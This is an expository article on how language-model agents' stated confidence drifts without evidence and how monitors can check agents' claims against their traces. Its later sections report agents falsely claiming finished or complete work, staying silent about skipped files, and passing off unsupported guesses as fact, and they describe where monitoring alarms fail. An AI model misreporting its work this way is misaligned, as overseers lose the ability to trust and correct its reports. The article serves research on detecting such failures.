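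A check supports only the claim it tests. Confirming that 40 × 30 = 1,200 makes the arithmetic certain but doesn't establish that the connection limit caused the outage. An engineer could test that by raising the limit in a test environment, replaying the traffic and seeing whether the timeouts stop.

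## Experiments on confidence with and without new evidence

The most direct way to test whether a language model's confidence depends on evidence is to send it a message that contains no evidence. Zhang and colleagues did this with two guessing games. In the object game, the model guesses an object, such as a television, from the answers to yes/no questions. In the city game, it guesses a city from answers such as "Asia", "inland" and "tropical".

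### A placebo in place of a hint

To prepare the games, Zhang and colleagues had one language model give hints about a secret object or city while another guessed. They kept only the games that ended with a correct guess and no other possible answer, which left 226 objects and 223 cities. The models under test then read these finished conversations up to a certain point, so they could not influence which questions came next.

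At each point, the test compared a model's confidence before and after the next hint. Zhang and colleagues then replaced that hint with a placebo, such as "Are there roads in the city?" or "Is it what it is?", each with the answer "Yes". Every city has roads, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and confidence shouldn't change.

The researchers tested four open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 72 billion. They measured confidence in five ways: asking the model directly, asking it to reason first, sampling repeatedly, P(True) and P(Sufficient). Testing each model with each measure in two games gave 40 comparisons. Average confidence changed significantly in 27 of them after a real hint and in 18 after a placebo. If placebos had no effect, a test at the usual 5% level would find about two significant changes by chance.

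However, at least 11 of the 18 significant changes after a placebo were falls. The experiment shows that confidence often moves without evidence, but not that longer conversations generally make models more confident. Averaging each measure over the four models and both games gives these changes, in percentage points:

| Measure | After a real hint | After a placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Plain asking | +2.5 | −1.0 |
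| Asking for reasoning first | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| Repeated sampling | +5.8 | −0.5 |
| P(True) | +7.3 | +0.9 |
| P(Sufficient) | +8.1 | −7.3 |

When models were simply asked for their confidence, their answers hardly changed after real hints, so the method is less safe than the last column suggests. In the object game, the smaller Llama model gave an average confidence of 91% before the hint, although only about a quarter of its guesses over the whole game were right. A monitor can't use a confidence figure that stays near 90% whatever happens.

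P(True) changed little on average because placebos lowered it by 3.9 points in the object game and raised it by 5.6 points in the city game. With the larger Qwen model, a placebo in the city game raised average confidence by 14.61 points, from 51.98% to 66.59%. A real hint raised it by 29.27 points, about twice as much. For a single claim, a rise from 52% to 67% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. With the smaller Llama model, the placebo raised P(True) by 11.75 points and the real hint raised it by only 9.69.

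### Asking whether the information is sufficient

P(Sufficient), unlike P(True), should be high only when the hints rule out every other answer. Suppose the hints are "Asia", "inland", "tropical" and "Southeast Asia", and the model guesses Bogor in Indonesia. The guess may be right, so P(True) could reasonably be 10%, but P(Sufficient) should be close to zero because Chiang Mai in Thailand also fits the hints.

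This measure separated real hints from placebos most clearly. With the larger Llama model in the city game, it rose from 14.27% to 27.58% after a real hint and fell to 2.97% after a placebo. Zhang and colleagues take the fall as confirmation that the measure tracks evidence and not the number of turns. But a placebo doesn't change the list of possible cities, so the measure shouldn't change either. An unjustified fall is less dangerous than an unjustified rise, since it makes an agent look for more evidence instead of acting. It could still make a well-supported diagnosis look weak just because the agent's last tool call returned nothing useful.

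The measure failed with the larger Qwen model. In the city game, a real hint lowered it from 64.96% to 51.98% and a placebo lowered it to 53.16%, so an operator who saw a fall of 12 points couldn't tell which had caused it. In the object game, it stayed at about 80% with either one. Yet over whole city games, the same measure scored 0.84 for this model, on a scale where 1 means that confidence was higher at every later turn. These results are hard to reconcile, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. An operator who wants to use P(Sufficient) should first try placebos on the model in question.

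### The same evidence in a different form

Confidence can also change when the same evidence is presented differently. Zhang and colleagues gave the models either the full conversation or a short summary of the same hints. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on average, but confidence differed much more. In the object game, the smaller Qwen model's P(Sufficient) was 63% after the conversation and 13% after the summary, while the larger Llama model's was 35% and 15%.

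Whether confidence was higher after the conversation or after the summary depended on the model as well as the measure. With plain asking in the city game, the smaller Llama model's confidence was 87% after the conversation and 73% after the summary, while the larger model's was 81% after the conversation and 88% after the summary.

Agents encounter this regularly because they summarise their own notes and many harnesses condense long contexts. Part of the rise from 60% to 90% in the outage example could come from the summary's format. A monitor would have to measure confidence immediately before and after each summary to distinguish such a change from the effect of evidence.

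### Debates between identical models

In a debate, a model receives plenty of new material, but the average confidence of the two sides still shouldn't change. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models argue for or against six policy motions, such as whether the G20 countries should share one carbon market. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing round. After every speech, each debater bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory, with the number standing for its chance of winning. There were 60 debates in each of four set-ups, and therefore 120 debaters:

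| Set-up | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.92% | 83.26% | 10.34 |
| Identical copies | 64.08% | 75.20% | 11.12 |
| Identical copies, told that the odds are even | 50.00% | 57.08% | 7.08 |
| Identical copies, each shown the other's bets | 63.50% | 74.15% | 10.65 |

Only one side can win, so their probabilities of winning must add up to 100% in every round. A strong rebuttal may justify more confidence on one side, but the other side's confidence should then fall by the same amount. In 62% of the debates between different models, both sides finished with confidence above 75%.

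The cleanest test is the set of debates in which each model faced an identical copy of itself and was told that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. A debater facing a different model might have some reason for higher confidence, but these debaters had none, and their average opening bet was 50.00%. Both debaters then received the same earlier speeches, so nothing in the debate could justify a higher average.

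One side of a motion may be easier to argue. A panel of model judges picked the opposition as the winner in 72% of debates between different models, although the panel was unanimous in only 38% of cases. But a debater that accounted for this advantage should have bet more when opposing the motion and less when proposing it, leaving its average bet at 50%.

The average rise of seven points was uneven across models. Six of the ten became significantly more confident, while o3-mini and QwQ-32B finished where they had started, at about 50%. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 36% to 54% and Qwen-Max from 43% to 62%. These two accounted for about half of the average rise, and part of their increase was a correction because they had started too low. The other eight rose from 52.6% to 56.9% on average. Each model's figures come from only 12 debaters, so the differences between models are uncertain.

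The bets may not reflect what the debaters believed either. According to Prasad and Nguyen's instructions to a grading model, a winner received its own bet and its opponent's, while a loser forfeited its bet. Under such rules, expected winnings change in proportion to the bet, so the most profitable bet is always 0 or 100, whatever the debater thinks its chances are. The payoff is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and some of the rise in the bets could be strategic. The grading model also compared the bets with the debaters' private notes. Where the notes contained a number, the bet was inconsistent with it in 9% to 20% of cases, depending on the set-up.

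Prompts reduced the rise in confidence, but the debaters remained overconfident. When Prasad and Nguyen told debaters facing an identical copy to consider why their opponent could win, the rise shrank from 11 points to 3. Falsely telling them that their opponent was highly skilled reduced it to 7. In both cases the average closing bet was still about 70%, roughly 20 points too high. An operator who measured only the change in confidence would think the first prompt had almost solved the problem.

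### Reasoning without new observations

A model can also become more confident through its own reasoning, without an opponent. He et al. looked for this with the Martingale Score, which is positive if high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. They used forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, which the model had to accept or reject based on the abstract and reviews.

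Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered these questions with each of three prompts. One told the model to think critically, another told it to keep to its initial belief, and the third gave no such instruction. The models either reasoned step by step, known as chain of thought, or debated with a copy of themselves. For each type of question and method, this gives 18 scores:

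| Questions | Chain of thought: positive scores | Average score | Debate: positive scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 18 of 18 | 0.037 | 6 of 18 | −0.010 |
| Opinions | 18 of 18 | 0.102 | 17 of 18 | 0.072 |
| Papers | 15 of 18 | 0.057 | 18 of 18 | 0.143 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, 48 of them significantly. At the average score for forecasts, beliefs of 20% and 80% move about two points further apart at each reasoning step. For opinions, they move six points further apart.

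All three negative scores came from papers, with the prompt that told models to keep to their initial belief, which is the opposite of the expected result. He and colleagues give a higher average of 0.086 for papers, but that appears to be the average of the scores with the minus signs removed.

Debate gave mixed results. On forecasts, most scores were negative and none of the positive ones was significant, so debating with a copy may have reduced entrenchment. On papers, the average score was higher with debate than with chain of thought. An operator therefore can't assume that debate will keep an agent open to changing its beliefs.

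Asking for critical thinking made little difference overall. The average score was 0.072 with that prompt, 0.075 with no instruction and 0.082 with the prompt to keep to the initial belief, differences well within the margin of error. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, a much more specific instruction, to think about why the opponent could win, had a clear effect. The two experiments measure different things, but the contrast suggests that an agent needs to be told which alternative to consider, such as a network fault in the outage example.

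He and colleagues also compared Martingale Scores with accuracy. In forecasting, set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. For chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by always answering 50%, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25. The association remained after allowing for differences between models, prompts and methods.

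This doesn't establish that entrenchment causes the errors, because a model that knows little about a subject could both forecast badly and argue for its first guess. For paper acceptance, the study didn't demonstrate a link between entrenchment and accuracy, which He and colleagues attribute to noise in acceptance decisions.

All of these scores rely on GPT-4o's reading of the reasoning, not on the models' own figures. Readings by three other language models correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and He and colleagues conclude that a biased judge is highly unlikely to explain their results. But if the later steps influence every judge's reading of the first step, the judges will agree and all the scores will be too high. In the earlier example, a modest influence of this kind gave a perfect Bayesian a score of 0.06. That is higher than the average for forecasts, so the forecasting result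 is less secure than the one for opinions.

### Persuasion that corrects confident errors

Confidence and accuracy can both rise during a debate. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answer 10,112 yes/no questions about cause and effect. In one question, talent and effort both help students get into an elite institution, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. The models had to decide whether talent affects effort. One model answered "yes" because of the correlation. The other pointed out that students with less talent need more effort to get in, so the correlation appears among admitted students even if neither affects the other. The first model then changed its answer to "no", the correct answer.

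One model answered first and the other examined its reasoning. If they disagreed, the first could defend or change its answer, and the second could then reply. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1. In 577 cases (5.7% of all questions), the first model gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence, and the debate corrected it.

Confidence rose as well, especially when the models agreed immediately or when one persuaded the other. Some of this rise was justified. If a model that is right 84% of the time and one that is right 78% of the time erred independently, their agreement would justify about 95% confidence. But the second model had already seen the first one's answer, so its agreement was weaker evidence.

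A model that changed its answer was often more confident in the new answer than it had been in the old one. The martingale property applies to confidence in a fixed claim, so this doesn't violate it. For example, a model that goes from 70% confidence in "yes" to 90% confidence in "no" has lowered its confidence in "yes" to 10%.

Models that kept their answers are more worrying, because their confidence didn't fall after criticism. Suppose a model is 90% confident in "yes" and another model, right 80% of the time, independently answers "no". The odds of "yes" should fall from 9 to 2.25 (9 × 0.2/0.8), or 69% confidence. Staying at 90% is reasonable only if the model can show what is wrong with the objection. A rule that flags unsupported rises in confidence would miss this failure, because the model's confidence hasn't changed.

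Vamosi and Forkert also found that the models were more likely to give in to a more confident opponent. It is unclear whether the models were responding to better arguments in the confident criticisms or to the stated confidence figure itself. If the figure alone is persuasive, one agent's unfounded confidence could spread to agents working with it. An operator could prevent this by removing confidence figures from messages between agents.

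These results are weak evidence of how confident models would be in ordinary use, because Vamosi and Forkert told the models to be confident after early tests in which the models overthought the questions and doubted their answers. Neither model reported confidence below 60%, and before the debates both were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. The questions also have definite answers that a critic can check by calculation, unlike Prasad and Nguyen's policy motions. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, each model also had to defend its assigned side, so it couldn't change its mind in response to a good argument.

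### Newer models and agents that use tools

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. A limited search found no repeats of the placebo, debate or Martingale Score experiments on models released in 2026, and no placebo test on agents that use tools. Some evidence exists on how such agents' confidence changes while they work, but it can't isolate the effect of having no new evidence, because the tools keep returning new results.

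Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the software issues in SWE-bench Verified. After every tool call, they asked the model to estimate the probability that it would eventually succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know each task.

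This comes close to a martingale test. The claim "I will complete this task" stays the same throughout a run, and so does the share of tasks the model eventually completes. Overconfidence can therefore grow only if average confidence rises, which shouldn't happen however informative the tool results are. The argument holds only if the early and late averages cover the same tasks, which they may not, because short runs have no late steps. The test also can't distinguish agents that treated old results as new from agents that gave new results too much weight.

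Xuan and colleagues mention another possible cause, that agents may overestimate their ability simply because tools are available. In that case, their confidence would already be too high before any tool returned a result.

Evidence of failure can also have too little effect. In another experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models received a series of nine programming jobs and could accept or decline each one. Success earned $1, failure cost $1, and the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each job. The models could see the results of all the jobs they had accepted so far. Every model's average estimate of its chances was still above 50% at the ninth job, and GPT-4.1's estimate had barely changed.

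Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the jobs, but its stated confidence fell much less. An agent's decisions can therefore reflect bad experience that its stated confidence does not. A monitor that records only stated confidence would miss that the agent had become more careful, and could presumably also miss an agent becoming less careful.

The most recent evidence is more favourable. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, on difficult research questions. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls per run to search the web and open pages, and they stated their confidence at every step. Compared with the average over the first 70% of the run, final confidence was 15 points higher in runs that ended with a correct answer and 6 points lower in runs that ended with a wrong one.

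This is roughly the pattern to expect if confidence responds to evidence. About 40% of the answers were correct, so confidence rose by an average of about 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 6 = 2.4 points over all runs. For a fixed claim, the average change should be zero, but these agents often changed their answers, and confidence in an agent's current answer can rise legitimately. These averages don't suggest a large unsupported rise, although some runs could still contain one.

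Final confidence also distinguished successful runs from failed ones well, with a discrimination of 85%. But halfway through a run, no confidence measure had a discrimination above 60%, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 70%. Combining several measures didn't help.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the agents' frequent changes of direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It began by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence, then changed its search twice while its confidence fell to 55%. A page about Francis L. Bartels raised its confidence to 85%, and it then confirmed him as the answer with 95% confidence. The early figures were of little use in judging the final answer because they referred to lines of search that the agent later abandoned. On one of the benchmarks,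 87% of runs contained at least one change of direction, with an average of 8.5 changes per run.

The city game shows the same problem. With repeated sampling and the larger Llama model, confidence in the model's current guess had almost no tendency to rise as hints accumulated, scoring 0.03 on the scale where 1 means a rise at every turn. Confidence in the correct city scored 0.63, so the hints were having an effect, but the model's changing guesses hid it.

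Li and colleagues advise operators to let the agent finish and then use its final confidence to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their tests than intervening during a run. Their advice is about predicting failure, so a monitor can still check during a run whether evidence in the trace supports a particular rise in confidence. It should do this before the agent takes an action that a restart can't undo.

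An operator could run the missing placebo test on recorded traces. In the outage example, the harness would stop the run after step 2 and make three copies. One copy would receive the database's performance figures, another the same log lines again, and the third nothing. The harness would then prompt each copy, in the same words, for the probability that the database is at fault.

The copy that receives nothing is needed because asking again may itself change the answer. Any consistent difference between that copy and the one with the repeated log lines must come from the repetition. If this difference has a standard deviation of 20 points across outages, about 125 outages give an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of 5 points. The operator doesn't need to know what caused the outages, and can repeat the test whenever the model or harness changes.

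## Checking an agent's claims against its evidence

To compare an agent's confidence with its evidence, a monitor has to know which entries in the trace support which claims. It can work this out in five steps:

1. Split the agent's output into separate claims.
2. Link each claim to a tool result or other source in the trace.
3. Test whether that source supports the claim.
4. Grade the source for relevance, freshness and independence.
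5. Exclude the agent's own earlier text as new support.

Suppose the final report on the outage reads: "Queries were timing out. I checked the database. The database caused the outage (90% confidence)." The check would give these results:

| Claim | Evidence in the trace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Queries were timing out | Log lines from step 2 | Supported |
| The agent checked the database | Two reads of the shop's log, no query to the database | Contradicted |
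| The database caused the outage | The same log lines, which also fit a network fault or a bad release | Not established |

A single verdict on the whole report would hide these differences, which is why the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues for tracing evidence claim by claim. But the monitor can check only the claims it extracts, and *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) warns that incomplete extraction silently narrows what the check can detect. For example, if extraction misses a false claim such as "I checked the database", the monitor will not flag it.

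### Linking a claim to its source

The evidence needed to check a claim depends on what it says. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) requires two separate trace events for a claim about the order of two actions. To confirm that an agent never called a tool, it searches every recorded call. *EIO-Agents* (2026) accepts a tool result as proof of what an agent did only if the claim also cites the call that produced it. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) ties each claim to an exact passage, the version of the source and the steps the agent had carried out by then. The version matters for a log file, which may have changed by the time anyone checks it.

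*AgentLTL* (2026) describes a test of support that takes little compute. It checks whether every identifier, file path and number in the answer appears in some tool output. This would catch an invented server name, but it would pass the diagnosis in the outage example because the log mentions the database. It would also flag a correct calculation, such as the total of 1,200 connections in the earlier example, because that number appears in no tool output.

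A stricter test is whether the source entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true whenever the source is. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker and kept only the output line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean". The saved line entails that the check ran, but not that it found no errors, and a later check found one.

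A tool result rarely entails a diagnosis, because most observations fit more than one cause. For claims about causes, the monitor therefore has to estimate a likelihood ratio instead of testing for entailment.

### How accurate is claim checking?

Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support.

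They also built a detector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the trace up to that point. Its instructions draw on eleven kinds of false report that they had found in other sessions. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims:

| Method | Unfaithful claims detected | Flags that were correct | Faithful claims flagged |
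|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 87.0% | 90.9% | 2.2% |
| Simple question | 59.7% | 78.8% | 4.2% |

These rates imply that about 20% of the claims were unfaithful. If only 2% were, 44% of the detector's flags would be correct. If each report contained six faithful claims, each with a 2.2% chance of a false alarm, about one report in eight would get at least one false alarm. The hosting company handles 2,000 reports a day, so about 250 of them would be wrongly flagged.

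The detector raised some false alarms because it required too much evidence. For example, one agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The file hadn't existed before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. The detector still flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's output, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

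An agent can do well on tasks and still make claims that people can't check. In *VeriGraph* (2026), a data-analysis agent that learned from worked examples could ground 85% of its claims in evidence. With training that rewarded only correct final answers, the share was 76%.

### False reports of finished work

Most of the false claims that Yang and colleagues classified overstated what the agent had achieved. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested twelve models for this kind of overstatement, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each agent to review a set of files and report how it had scoped the review. Their software then searched the trace for lines unique to each file and credited the agent with the whole file if it found even one.

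Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). Of the reports from those runs, 53% explicitly claimed a complete review, 27% didn't mention the gap and 20% admitted it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

The models misled in different ways. Of Grok 4.6's 82 incomplete reviews, 8 contained an explicit false claim that the review was complete, and another 54 didn't mention the gap. A monitor that looked only for false statements would miss those 54, so it should also compare the files the agent opened with the files listed in its instructions.

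False completion reports are much rarer in some other tests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on small repositories in which a shortcut could look like finished work. Each combination was run 12 times, and most had no runs in which the agent both took the shortcut and reported the job as done. Small repositories leave an agent less to skip than a long file review does, so operators should measure the rate on their own tasks.

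Reports that admit failure seem to need less checking. In *AgentSWE* (2026), 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none of them. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion.

A confident ending may mislead a model judge that reads the trace. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, of which 616 ended with a false claim of success. Five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to distinguish these from real successes. The best judge's discrimination score was 64%, where 50% is chance. Giving the judges the full task specification, including requirements that the agent never saw, didn't raise the best score.

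A much simpler program that looked for word patterns reached 83%. When each method could flag a tenth of the runs, the program found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. However, half of the program's flags were false alarms, and its discrimination was only about 67% when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. In a small test, rewriting closing messages in a more confident style flipped 20–25% of the verdicts from both the program and the judges. The program had learned the wording typical of false reports in one setting, so a change of model or prompt could make it useless.

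Advani also reports 95% on a second benchmark, AppWorld, but there the program had to separate false claims of success from admitted failures. An operator can already do that by reading the status the agent recorded.

Checking the outcome of an agent's work avoids relying on the tone of its claims. In *Truthgate* (2026), the harness reruns the original tests on the agent's finished code and logs every change to a file. Its pilot gave a small model 36 impossible tasks and found no hidden failures, so the pilot shows little about how well the method catches such failures. Checking only that the agent ran some tests is not enough. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the two agents whose tool calls the author could read had run tests before their final message in all 288 steps, so this check would never have raised an alarm.

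### Relevance, freshness and independence

A genuine test result can still be the wrong evidence for a claim. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung when the user tried it. The test had only checked whether the plugin could start by itself, not inside the real program.

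In another case, an agent reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy" after a repair. The health check was real, but it applied to the version from before the repair. *Soei* (2026) addresses this with a rule that a task an agent claims to have finished counts as verified only if a test has passed since the last change.

Independence is harder to judge because the number of sources can be misleading. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate what three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each report is right 65% of the time. If such reports named the database as the cause of the outage, an initial confidence of 60% should change as follows:

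| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth in independent reports | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 6.4 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.9 | 81% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 | 77% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 1.9 | 74% |

Three reports with independent errors would therefore justify slightly more than the agent's 90%, but three copies of one report would not.

Shao and colleagues found that telling a model to count each source once can make its answers less accurate. When the reports had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, which typically moved their answers about 21 percentage points away from the correct probability. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate with independent reports and more accurate with exact copies. A monitor should therefore group reports by how closely their errors are related,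 not just by source name.

The text of two matching reports doesn't show whether they are independent or one is a copy of the other. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule that uses only the reports' content can be right in both cases. Different wording can make a copy look independent. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of 80 false claims when given three identical reports of each, and all 80 when the three reports were worded differently. A note that the reports shared one source affected its answers, but not those of two smaller models.

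### Guesses that return as evidence

Agents can mistake an earlier guess for independent evidence. Suppose the agent investigating the outage saves "the database may be unstable" to its long-term memory, and a later summary shortens this to "the database is unstable". The following week, another agent retrieves the note, finds timeouts in a new log and concludes that two sources point to the database. But one of those sources is only the first agent's guess, and the note no longer records that the agent was 60% confident.

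AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* recommends checking a statement against its source before storing it, then saving the result with the statement. If a stored statement proves false, the system should flag everything else the agent wrote in that session and alert the agents that may have read it. Not all memory systems make this possible. According to a comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), some lose the link to the original source when they update a memory.

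The audit in *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) compares each memory with the passages it cites, and then with up to 12 other passages that predate the memory. This distinguishes a memory with no support from a sound one that cites its sources incompletely. The audit doesn't accept earlier memories from the same history as independent evidence.

Unsupported confidence drift can also occur in words instead of numbers when one agent passes its findings to another. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent was trying to find out why an audio player was silent. A helper agent suggested that one component *might* not be receiving sound. The final report stated as fact that the component produced a stream without sound, although no test had isolated that component.

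Groups of agents can amplify a false claim. In the simulated discussions of *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), 83% of the agents that initially held only the true account had also picked up the false one by the next round. Only 38% of those with the false account picked up the true one. Voting may not help, because agents that read the same material can repeat the same mistake. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups accepted rumours more than half the time under majority voting, and also when a judge with access to the original material decided.

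Signing messages doesn't solve this either. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes agents that confirmed one another's false belief about how an evaluation would score them. Their signatures showed who had sent each message, but none of the agents had tested the belief. Each message between agents should therefore cite the original observation, so the monitor can count that observation once, however many agents repeat it.

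### Combining confidence across steps and agents

Accurate confidence at each step doesn't determine confidence in the whole run, which also depends on whether errors tend to occur in the same runs. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and is right to be 95% confident in each. If errors occur independently, all ten steps are correct in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰). If all the errors occur in the same runs, all ten are correct in 95% of runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

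Combining the confidence of several agents raises a similar problem. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, studied pairs of models that answered a question, exchanged their reasoning once and answered again. For each model, their method keeps the second answer only if confidence has risen by more than a learned amount. It then combines the two remaining confidence figures, c₁ and c₂. If the models agree and their evidence is independent, the combined confidence is

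c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

Two models that agree, each with 80% confidence, would give a combined confidence of 0.64/0.68, or 94%. If they disagree, the system chooses the more confident model's answer and reports a confidence of c₁(1 − c₂) / (c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁)). For example, if the first model is 80% confident and the second is 60% confident, the system reports 73% confidence in the first model's answer.

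These formulas made the pairs overconfident because the models' evidence overlapped. Elahi and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a discount, w, which they fitted on separate data. The fitted w was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At that median, two agreeing models that are each 80% confident give a combined confidence of 86% instead of 94%.

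For two equally confident models, w should be 0.5 if they had exactly the same evidence, because the second would add nothing, and 1 if their evidence was independent. The median of 0.65 is closer to the value for total overlap. Some of the correction may have another cause, because keeping the second answer only when confidence has risen favours readings that are too high by chance, and the discount would correct for that too.

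The discount roughly halved the main method's average expected calibration error, from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. It barely changed which answers ranked as most reliable. The experiments tested 30 pairs of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on five sets of questions with a single exchange. An operator with more agents or longer discussions would therefore need to fit a new discount.

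Without such a correction, confidence can become unrelated to accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents using the small model Ministral debated difficult arithmetic problems. Their average confidence was 98%, but only 14% of their answers were correct.

### One alarm for both signals

An operator can combine the check on confidence with the check on evidence. For example, an untested rule could flag a claim when the ratio of its new odds to its old odds, which measures the strength of evidence implied by the change, exceeds 2 and no new independent item has entered the trace. Under this rule, confidence could rise from 60% to 75% without an alarm.

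The old odds must come from the time of the last new item of evidence, not from the agent's last statement. Otherwise an agent could go from 60% to 74% and then to 85% without triggering an alarm, because each rise multiplies the odds by slightly less than 2, even though together they multiply the odds by 3.8.

| Step in the outage | New independent item? | Confidence | Implied strength | Alarm? |
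|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Reads the log | Yes | 60% | Starting point | No |
| 3. Reads the log again | No, the lines are identical | Not stated | – | No |
| 4. Summarises its notes | No, this is its own text | Not stated | – | No |
| 5. Writes the final report | No | 90% | 6 | Yes |

The harness holds the report and sends the agent back to collect evidence about the database. At step 6, while the shop is still down, the agent queries the database and finds that its processor load is normal. As calculated earlier, this result should cut the agent's confidence from 60% to 15% (odds of 0.18). The agent should withdraw its diagnosis and check the network and the new release.

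The calculation has to start from 60%, the last figure the evidence supported. If it started from 90%, the same result would leave confidence at 51%, and the database would still look like the most likely cause.

The query also reveals a weakness in the rule. If the agent ignored the result and repeated its 90%, the rule would raise no alarm, because a new independent item has entered the trace. The operator can fix this by estimating how strongly each new item supports or weakens the claim, then dividing the agent's stated odds by the odds that the evidence justifies. An alarm sounds if the result exceeds 2:

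| Confidence after the query | Stated odds / justified odds | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 60% | 8.5 | No alarm | Alarm |
| 90% | 51 | No alarm | Alarm |

The revised rule also catches an agent whose confidence stays at 60% when it should have fallen. But someone has to estimate the strength of each item of evidence, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can cause a false alarm. The original rule only requires checking whether an item is new and independent.

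### Where the alarm fails

Missing logs cause false alarms. If the agent queried a database but the harness failed to record the result, a justified rise in confidence looks unsupported. Smyth and colleagues had to collect the records of helper agents separately before they could tell which files an agent had covered. Even with careful searching, Yang and colleagues couldn't settle 56 of 395 disputed claims because the records didn't show the relevant state of the work. A monitor should therefore have a separate "unresolved" verdict and request a fresh check, instead of treating missing evidence as proof of a false claim. Tamper-proofing protects logs from later changes, but *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that signing a record doesn't make its content true.

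True claims from the model's background knowledge can also trigger the alarm. Suppose the agent remembers from its training that the shop's new software release has a bug that leaves connections open. That could justify becoming much more confident that the release is the cause, but nothing in the trace supports the added confidence. The agent can usually resolve the alarm by looking up the bug, which also protects against a false or outdated memory. The operator could keep an approved list of well-known facts, such as the normal effects of a command.

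A wrong source has the opposite effect. If an outdated status page reports a database failure, the agent can quote it accurately, and both versions of the rule may accept a rise in confidence to 90%, because entailment shows only that the claim follows from the source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models adopt another system's error more often when it matches an answer they already consider plausible. So an agent that already suspects the database is especially likely to believe this page. The monitor needs each source's error rate, and a claim that could lead to a restart should have support from a second source with different weaknesses.

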